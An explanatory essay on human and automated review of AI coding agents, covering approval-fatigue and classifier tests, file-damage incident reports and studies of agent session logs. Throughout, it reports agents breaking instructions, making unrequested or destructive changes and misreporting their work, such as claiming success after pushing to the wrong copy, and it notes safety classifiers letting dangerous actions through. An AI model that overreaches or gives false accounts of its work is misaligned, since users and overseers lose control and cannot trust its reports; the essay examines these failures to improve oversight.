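Researchers have to include some permission prompts that deserve refusal to find out whether people read them. Anthropic did this in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no harmful effect.

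Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that approves or blocks actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The announcement's counts of where the two disagreed allow the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

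The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester for every action would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

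Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the best available measurement of approval fatigue in a coding agent, and it agrees with older research on vigilance. In real use, people refuse about 3% of all prompts, so late in a session, testers refused clearly dangerous commands hardly more often than users refuse prompts in general.

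Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start.

Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before they had seen many prompts. They caught a much smaller share than the user in the earlier invented example of selective asking, who noticed 60% of bad changes when the agent asked only ten times. Showing fewer prompts may therefore not be enough unless the prompts also become easier to judge.

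The testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were plainly dangerous, so the result doesn't show whether a user would question a sensible-looking edit that sets a link to expire after 24 hours.

### From prompts to automated approval

Many users had already removed the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed any command or was about as permissive in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex users who were tired of prompts also switched to full access, wrote very broad rules or approved commands they did not understand.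 So for many people, the realistic alternative to automated approval was no review.

Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex to illustrate how automated approval reduces interruptions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the area where Codex may work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

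Answering 720 prompts at 20 seconds each would take the user four hours. The three remaining questions would take 15 minutes, even at five minutes each.

The estimate for safety is rougher because it combines two companies' tests. In a synthetic test, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90% of the actions in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted. If it did equally well on the 720 requests and all seven of its rejections were right, about eight requests deserved refusal. A user who noticed 13.6% of such actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would have answered 720 prompts to stop about one of them. OpenAI says that the proportions depend on the work and the settings, but even a user who noticed several times as many would have stopped fewer than the reviewer did.

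Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It tested an earlier version of the mode's classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and OpenAI likewise warns that its reviewer does not guarantee security.

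Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted-command test, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Flagging more harmless auto mode sessions, for example, would lower that mode's rate without making it safer.

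In OpenAI's illustration, the 9,280 actions inside the boundary needed no approval. Claude Code's auto mode likewise leaves edits to project files for the user to review later. Most implicit decisions are in such edits. Removing permission prompts therefore doesn't make a decision like the 24-hour links harder to notice, but the user can notice it only in a later review, which they may skip.

### 290 reports of damaged, deleted and exposed files

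*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports about coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports are from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm from it. The researchers developed their categories on 100 reports, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

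In 105 of the reports, the way users reviewed the agent's actions, or the lack of review, contributed to the incident. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. Six reports involved both. In one report, Codex was replacing a single word in a file, but the prompt displayed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Other prompts named a program to run without showing its contents.

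Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from approval fatigue, because a fresh and attentive user could not judge them either. They may partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly even early in a session, although the commands they reviewed were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

The 80 cases do not show that automatic approval makes accidents more likely. They are 28% of the reports, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, so people who turn off prompts would account for about that share even if they had accidents no more often than everyone else. The comparison is loose because the reports cover 13 products over two years and some people may not have mentioned their settings. To measure the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions with and without automatic approval ended without an accident.

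Public reports are also a poor guide to how often users miss harm, because people can't report what they never notice. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had noticed the harm, users noticed it immediately in 83%, found out later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%. The cases in which users remained unaware came from security researchers, most of whom were studying how agents could leak secrets without any visible sign.

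The incident reports are more useful for showing what happens after a mistake. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. This kind of harm is rare, which makes it harder to catch by hand, as with any rare fault. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible.

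Zhong and colleagues propose a system, YoloFS, that lets the agent work but keeps its changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks the user in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, which nobody can undo. The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent saw the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, so the user had to catch them.

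With this arrangement, users can see what a command did, so they no longer have to guess what it will do. A deleted folder would be obvious in a list of changed files, but the 24-hour links would still be easy to miss because they are one number inside one of the files.

### How the Claude Code team spends its reviewing time

Anthropic's developers have reduced human review further than those at most companies. Wang and two colleagues report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (October 2026) that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. It also tracks how often developers have to revert a change or deal with an incident. If those rates rise, developers are spending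 the time they saved on review repairing code.

At Anthropic, a change passes through several checks before a person sees it. The agent runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the earlier work. After the pull request opens, more agents look for bugs and vote on one another's findings, and the change gets a separate security review. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some files always need a person's approval, and *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists the code for billing, for automatic updates and for the team's automated checks. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the team can quickly switch a feature off.

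From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that developers reverted fell by more than 40%. A doubling with a 40% lower revert rate would mean about 20% more reverts in total, so users may have met slightly more faults even though each change was less likely to contain one. The models also improved during those months, and the team may have made its changes smaller, so these figures don't establish that the review process lowered the revert rate.

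Reverts also show only the problems that someone notices and cares enough to undo. If Claude Code's developers had merged a 24-hour link that the product's owner would have disliked, the change would count as a success until someone complained.

paddo objects that Claude does all the automated reviewing, so the reviewers may share the same blind spots however many of them vote. In paddo's own projects, other companies' models carried out 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. The numbers are rough. Many of the reviews covered the same code, so the serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code had also changed since Claude's review, and Claude itself judged which findings were real. Still, one of the bugs made a program count a refund twice, and two other models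 found it independently. Liu and Gao's finding that AI reviewers tend to accept false assurances is another reason not to treat several votes from one model as several opinions.

More automated review can also create work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewing agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider the approach.

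According to Anthropic's figures, as given in daily.dev's *Code Review for Claude Code*, 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced automated review, and 54% did afterwards. A comment doesn't necessarily prevent a fault, but most of the changes that people approved before automated review had apparently drawn little discussion.

### What the companies gain and what users stop seeing

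Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these results because they sell the work agents do, and an agent that doesn't wait for approval does more of it. Anthropic also sells automated code reviews, which cost $15 to $25 on average according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. In November, Anthropic launched another set of reviewing agents. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents them as a response to the backlog of unreviewed code that coding agents had created.

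The companies' interest is clearest in how they interpret their data. In its February study, Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, and advised governments not to require human approval of every action. According to the August announcement, business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. But early adopters may already have been more productive, and pull requests range from trivial to large.

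The planted-command test still supports the claim that auto mode stops more dangerous commands than people do when they answer today's prompts. The result is too large for a small bias to explain, and Anthropic has also published unfavorable figures about its product, such as the 17% miss rate. But the test did not include a version with a few well-explained prompts, so it can't show that people are unable to catch dangerous commands. An independent group could run that comparison, and would have less reason than Anthropic to prefer one result.

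Another objection is that people may learn something from prompts they approve, and the safety figures don't measure this. A developer can glance at a command to see whether the agent is taking the right approach, as some users did with the file names in Claude Code's activity feed.

How much users lose when approval prompts are removed depends on how closely they read them. Someone who approved everything within a second learned almost nothing from the prompts and loses little. But Anthropic's case for autonomy depends on experienced users monitoring the agent instead of approving each action, and they can only monitor what the product shows them. If the agent asks for approval less often and its activity feed is shorter, they have less to notice and fewer reasons to interrupt.

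Losing the agent's own questions may matter more than losing the permission prompts. When Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped of its own accord, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Questions about approaches and vague requests are the most likely to reveal an implicit decision, and auto mode encourages the agent to ask fewer of them. A company could automate approvals and still have the agent ask these questions, which would suit the many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous.

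Wang and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that review helps a team understand its own program as well as find faults. Their published measures of approvals, comments, waiting time, reverts and incidents don't cover that understanding. InfoQ reports that the team believes nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. That may work if each member knows some part of the program well. Willison reported in July that people on the team still reviewed critical changes themselves and relied on automated review more for the outer layers of the product.

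*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a team where an agent commonly answers reviewers' comments and repairs failed checks before the change's author returns. Osmani enjoys this more because it allows longer stretches of concentration. The author may also come back to a different version from the one they submitted.

The shop owner has no colleagues to test the password reset first and nobody on call to roll it back. If a classifier approves the new library and the agent's closing summary doesn't mention it, the owner may not learn about the library until it needs a security update.

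## What session logs and pull requests show about unrequested changes and agents' own reports

When a product approves an agent's actions automatically, the agent's closing summary may be the only report of the work that the user reads. Researchers have compared agents' reports with what the agents did in real sessions and pull requests. In one random sample, more than a third of the reports contained a false or unsupported claim. Reports also typically mention only a small part of what the agent did.

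### What users objected to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched session logs for moments when a user corrected an agent or complained about its work. The logs, which developers had made public, covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. About 60% of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest in terminal agents such as Claude Code.

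A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, quoting the log as evidence for each. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. Reviewers also read 30 whole sessions and rated coverage 1.77 out of 2, so the method seems to have missed few visible objections.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
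|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.33% | A user wanted a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow |
| Misread the user's intent | 26.95% | A user asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled, so the user asked how to reach the next page |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | An agent said that all 10 parts of a task were complete, but the feature failed when the user tried it because a database column was missing |
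| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | A user asked why one slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format, although the user wanted landscape throughout |

The other categories were faulty code (17.82%), a wrong diagnosis of the project (11.56%) and badly formed commands (2.87%). An episode can belong to more than one category.

In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the user's intent, the request had left an important gap. In these cases, the agent made an implicit decision that the user happened to notice. The slide example is different because the user asked a question and did not request a change. The audit rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treat edits made in response to a question as unauthorized. A developer who asks "why is this slow?" may not have decided whether to fix it, and if the agent rewrites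 the code, the developer is left with "changes they did not ask for and may not have read".

In 90.5% of episodes, the user lost only time and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% and after the user objected in 91%.

The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the decline may come from the spread of terminal agents, which had 0.05 episodes per message, compared with 0.13 for agents in editors. Violated instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while the share involving faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank.

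Broken instructions make up a growing share of episodes in both editors and terminals. The share involving inaccurate self-reports also grew overall, but the increase is not statistically significant in either group alone. It may therefore partly reflect the move to terminals, where inaccurate self-reports make up more of the episodes. Because the total is shrinking, a larger share does not mean that agents misreport their work more often than they used to.

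### Problems that drew no objection

These figures leave out problems that users did not notice or fixed without comment. Tang and colleagues excluded such cases because a log can't show that a silent user was unhappy.

The discarded episodes give some idea of how much is missing. The researchers had told the model to skip actions that nobody objected to, yet the paper's percentages imply that about 2,060 of the discarded episodes described an unrequested action with no visible objection. That is more than the roughly 1,640 episodes of overreach they kept. Some users may have welcomed the extra work, and others may never have seen it.

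*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes a method that removes parts of an agent's changes to find out which ones the task needed, so it doesn't depend on objections. This can expose superfluous code, but it would not flag the 24-hour limit if removing the limit broke the feature. The owner would object only to the number of hours.

Users often push back. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. An earlier release of this collection supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions.

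The pushback rate is far higher than the one episode per 20 messages that Tang and colleagues found in terminal sessions. Baumann and colleagues counted every message that corrected the agent. Tang and colleagues counted each dispute once, regardless of its length, and only if the log showed that the agent had departed from what the user wanted. Much of the pushback is therefore probably users giving the agent routine direction.

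Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% reached the users' commits. Agents rewrote some of the rest, and users left out much of it. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of its work was committed, compared with 55.9% when the user wrote part of the code. Agents may have done better work in the sessions with the higher rate, or users may have checked it less. An automatic scanner found about three times as many new security problems per line in the commits that agents wrote almost entirely, so the higher rate is weak evidence of better code.

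### How often reports are wrong

To measure how often agents misreport their work, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work, and another verified the result. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. The paper's accuracy figures for an automatic detector imply that about a fifth of all the claims were false or unsupported.

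An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of reports containing an error may be lower. The sample also comes from developers who chose to publish their logs, and most SWE-chat sessions are with Claude Code.

The researchers separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request had not changed. Another reported that its fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. A user who saw only that the tests or the health check had passed would have had no reason to doubt either report.

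Accurate reports can also omit things the user needs to know. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A reader could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log from the report alone. Most users don't want a list of every file the agent opened, so a low share isn't a fault in itself.

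More worryingly, the researchers found that reports leaned further towards the agent's original plan as the work departed from it, although reports were not generally closer to the plan than to what the agent did. A user who had approved a plan might therefore read a summary that suggested the agent had followed it when it had done something else.

### Descriptions of pull requests

Studies of pull requests look more reassuring, but three papers from early 2026 describe much older agents. All three used the same public collection, in which the agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

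Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that the description poorly matched the code in 406 of 23,247 agent-written pull requests, or 1.7%. They measured this with a formula based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions were changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

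The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code, and in 22.0% it understated how much had changed. Copilot's high rate may partly reflect that it opens a pull request before writing any code. If the work then stops early, the description can list a feature while the diff is empty. Projects merged only 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others.

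The other two papers found that descriptions were generally close to the changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. On four measures of text similarity, the agents' descriptions were slightly closer to the diffs than people's were. But the study included only merged pull requests, so it would have excluded most of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues found.

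Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described individual commits better than people did (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68) but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). The second score compares the pull request description with the commit messages, not with the code, so leaving a decision out of both doesn't lower the score.

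Text similarity is a poor way to find omissions. "Add password reset by emailed link" is similar to the shop's new code whether or not the description also mentions the 24 hours. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity measure on 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand, only 8% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches. Their own formula did much better but still missed 45% of the mismatches.

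The percentages in these studies differ so much mainly because they are shares of different things:

| Figure | Share of | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Gong and colleagues) | All 23,247 pull requests | Descriptions that clearly did not fit the code, according to a formula |
| 22.58% (Tang and colleagues) | 16,118 episodes in which users objected | Episodes in which the agent had misreported its work |
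| 37.24% (Yang and colleagues) | 435 randomly chosen reports | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim |

The 22.58% amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or roughly 18 per 100 sessions, though some sessions had several. The 37.24% is the most useful figure for deciding whether to believe a report, because that study checked individual claims whether or not anyone had complained, but its standard was strict. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, presumably because it counted only more serious cases.

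### Editing code that needs no more changes

An agent's edits don't reliably show that the code needed changing. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Java codebases that were already in good shape. Fifty were short, clean algorithm programs, and ten were student projects with top grades. Another AI model, playing a user who can't tell when code is good enough, asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to change.

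The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Measures of code quality improved mostly in the first turn, then levelled off while the agents kept editing. On the short programs, the models' edits before their first turn without a change totalled 8 to 31 times the length of the original program, on average. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest, after about three turns, but it resumed when asked again and changed more than any other model did after stopping.

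Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code in the same turn that they said no change was needed. On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns in which it said so. This result is less reliable because the researchers found the statements by searching for key phrases. When they tested the search, they counted a match as a false alarm if the agent had edited code in that turn. The same 170 or so turns therefore count both as search errors and as evidence that agents contradicted themselves.

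The simulated user asked for more refactoring every time, so the experiment shows agents giving in to requests rather than making unrequested changes. It can't show how long a real person would keep asking, or whether they would notice that the edits had stopped helping. The researchers also didn't check whether the programs still worked afterwards. Even so, when a user keeps asking an agent to "clean this up", more edits don't prove that the code was untidy.

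### Whether the trajectory helps a reviewer

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether AI reviewers find more problems when they have the trajectory as well as the diff. Agents wrote 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks. A model compared each solution with a reference solution and wrote 882 comments in total on the solutions' shortcomings. Every reviewer could read the diff and the rest of the program, and the researchers counted how many of these problems the reviewers found.

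| What else the reviewer received | Known problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% |
| The full trajectory | 25.87% |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.03% |
| The full trajectory, with instructions to turn it into a list of questions linked to evidence | 30.35% |

In one task, an agent wrote that it would add a new way of converting data and that developers' custom conversion rules would still apply. The reviewer therefore knew to test this, and it found that the new code ignored such a rule. But reviewers given the full trajectory opened only about a tenth of its text. In code written by GPT-5.6 Sol, they found slightly fewer problems than reviewers who saw only the diff.

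The gains may overstate the value of the trajectory, because reviewers who saw only the diff also lacked the original request, and part of the benefit may have come from learning what the user wanted. The researchers did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, but reviewers who made a list of questions wrote only slightly more comments than those with the diff alone (1,994 against 1,945), so they did not find more problems simply by commenting more. The reviewers who made a list still missed about 70% of the known problems, including some that the diff-only reviewers caught.

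All the reviewers were AI models, so it is unknown whether a trajectory would help human reviewers. People might give up on a long log, or the agent's explanation of its choices might reassure them so that they check less. Developers already skip most of agents' explanations. It would make sense to test the messages alone on people first, because they worked almost as well as the list of questions and are much shorter than the full trajectory.

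### What to check a summary against

Suppose the agent tells the shop owner: "Password reset is finished. Customers get a link by email, and all tests pass." Before this can stand in for reading the code, someone has to compare it with several other things:

| Compare the summary with | Question to ask | Problem this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The request and any earlier instructions | Did the agent do every part and keep to every limit? | An unfinished part or a broken instruction |
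| The diff | Is every described change there, and does the summary mention every important one? | A missing feature, or a new library that the summary leaves out |
| The trajectory | Which tests ran, on which version, and with what result? | A test that never ran or that checked older code |
| The running program | Does it behave as described in the cases that matter? | A reset link that works twice, or a fix that never reached the live site |

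The owner can compare the summary with the request and try the program without help, but would need a developer or another tool to check the diff and the trajectory. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the trajectory, using GPT-6 Astra and a guide to common kinds of misreporting. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

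Such a detector can check only what the report says. The agent's message to the shop owner doesn't mention how long links last, so the detector would miss the decision to make them last 24 hours. To find that decision, someone has to read the diff and look for choices the request left open. These studies did not test how well people or AI models can do this. Until a tool can do it reliably, users can rely on a summary that has passed every other check for what it mentions, but they still have to read the code to find what it leaves out.
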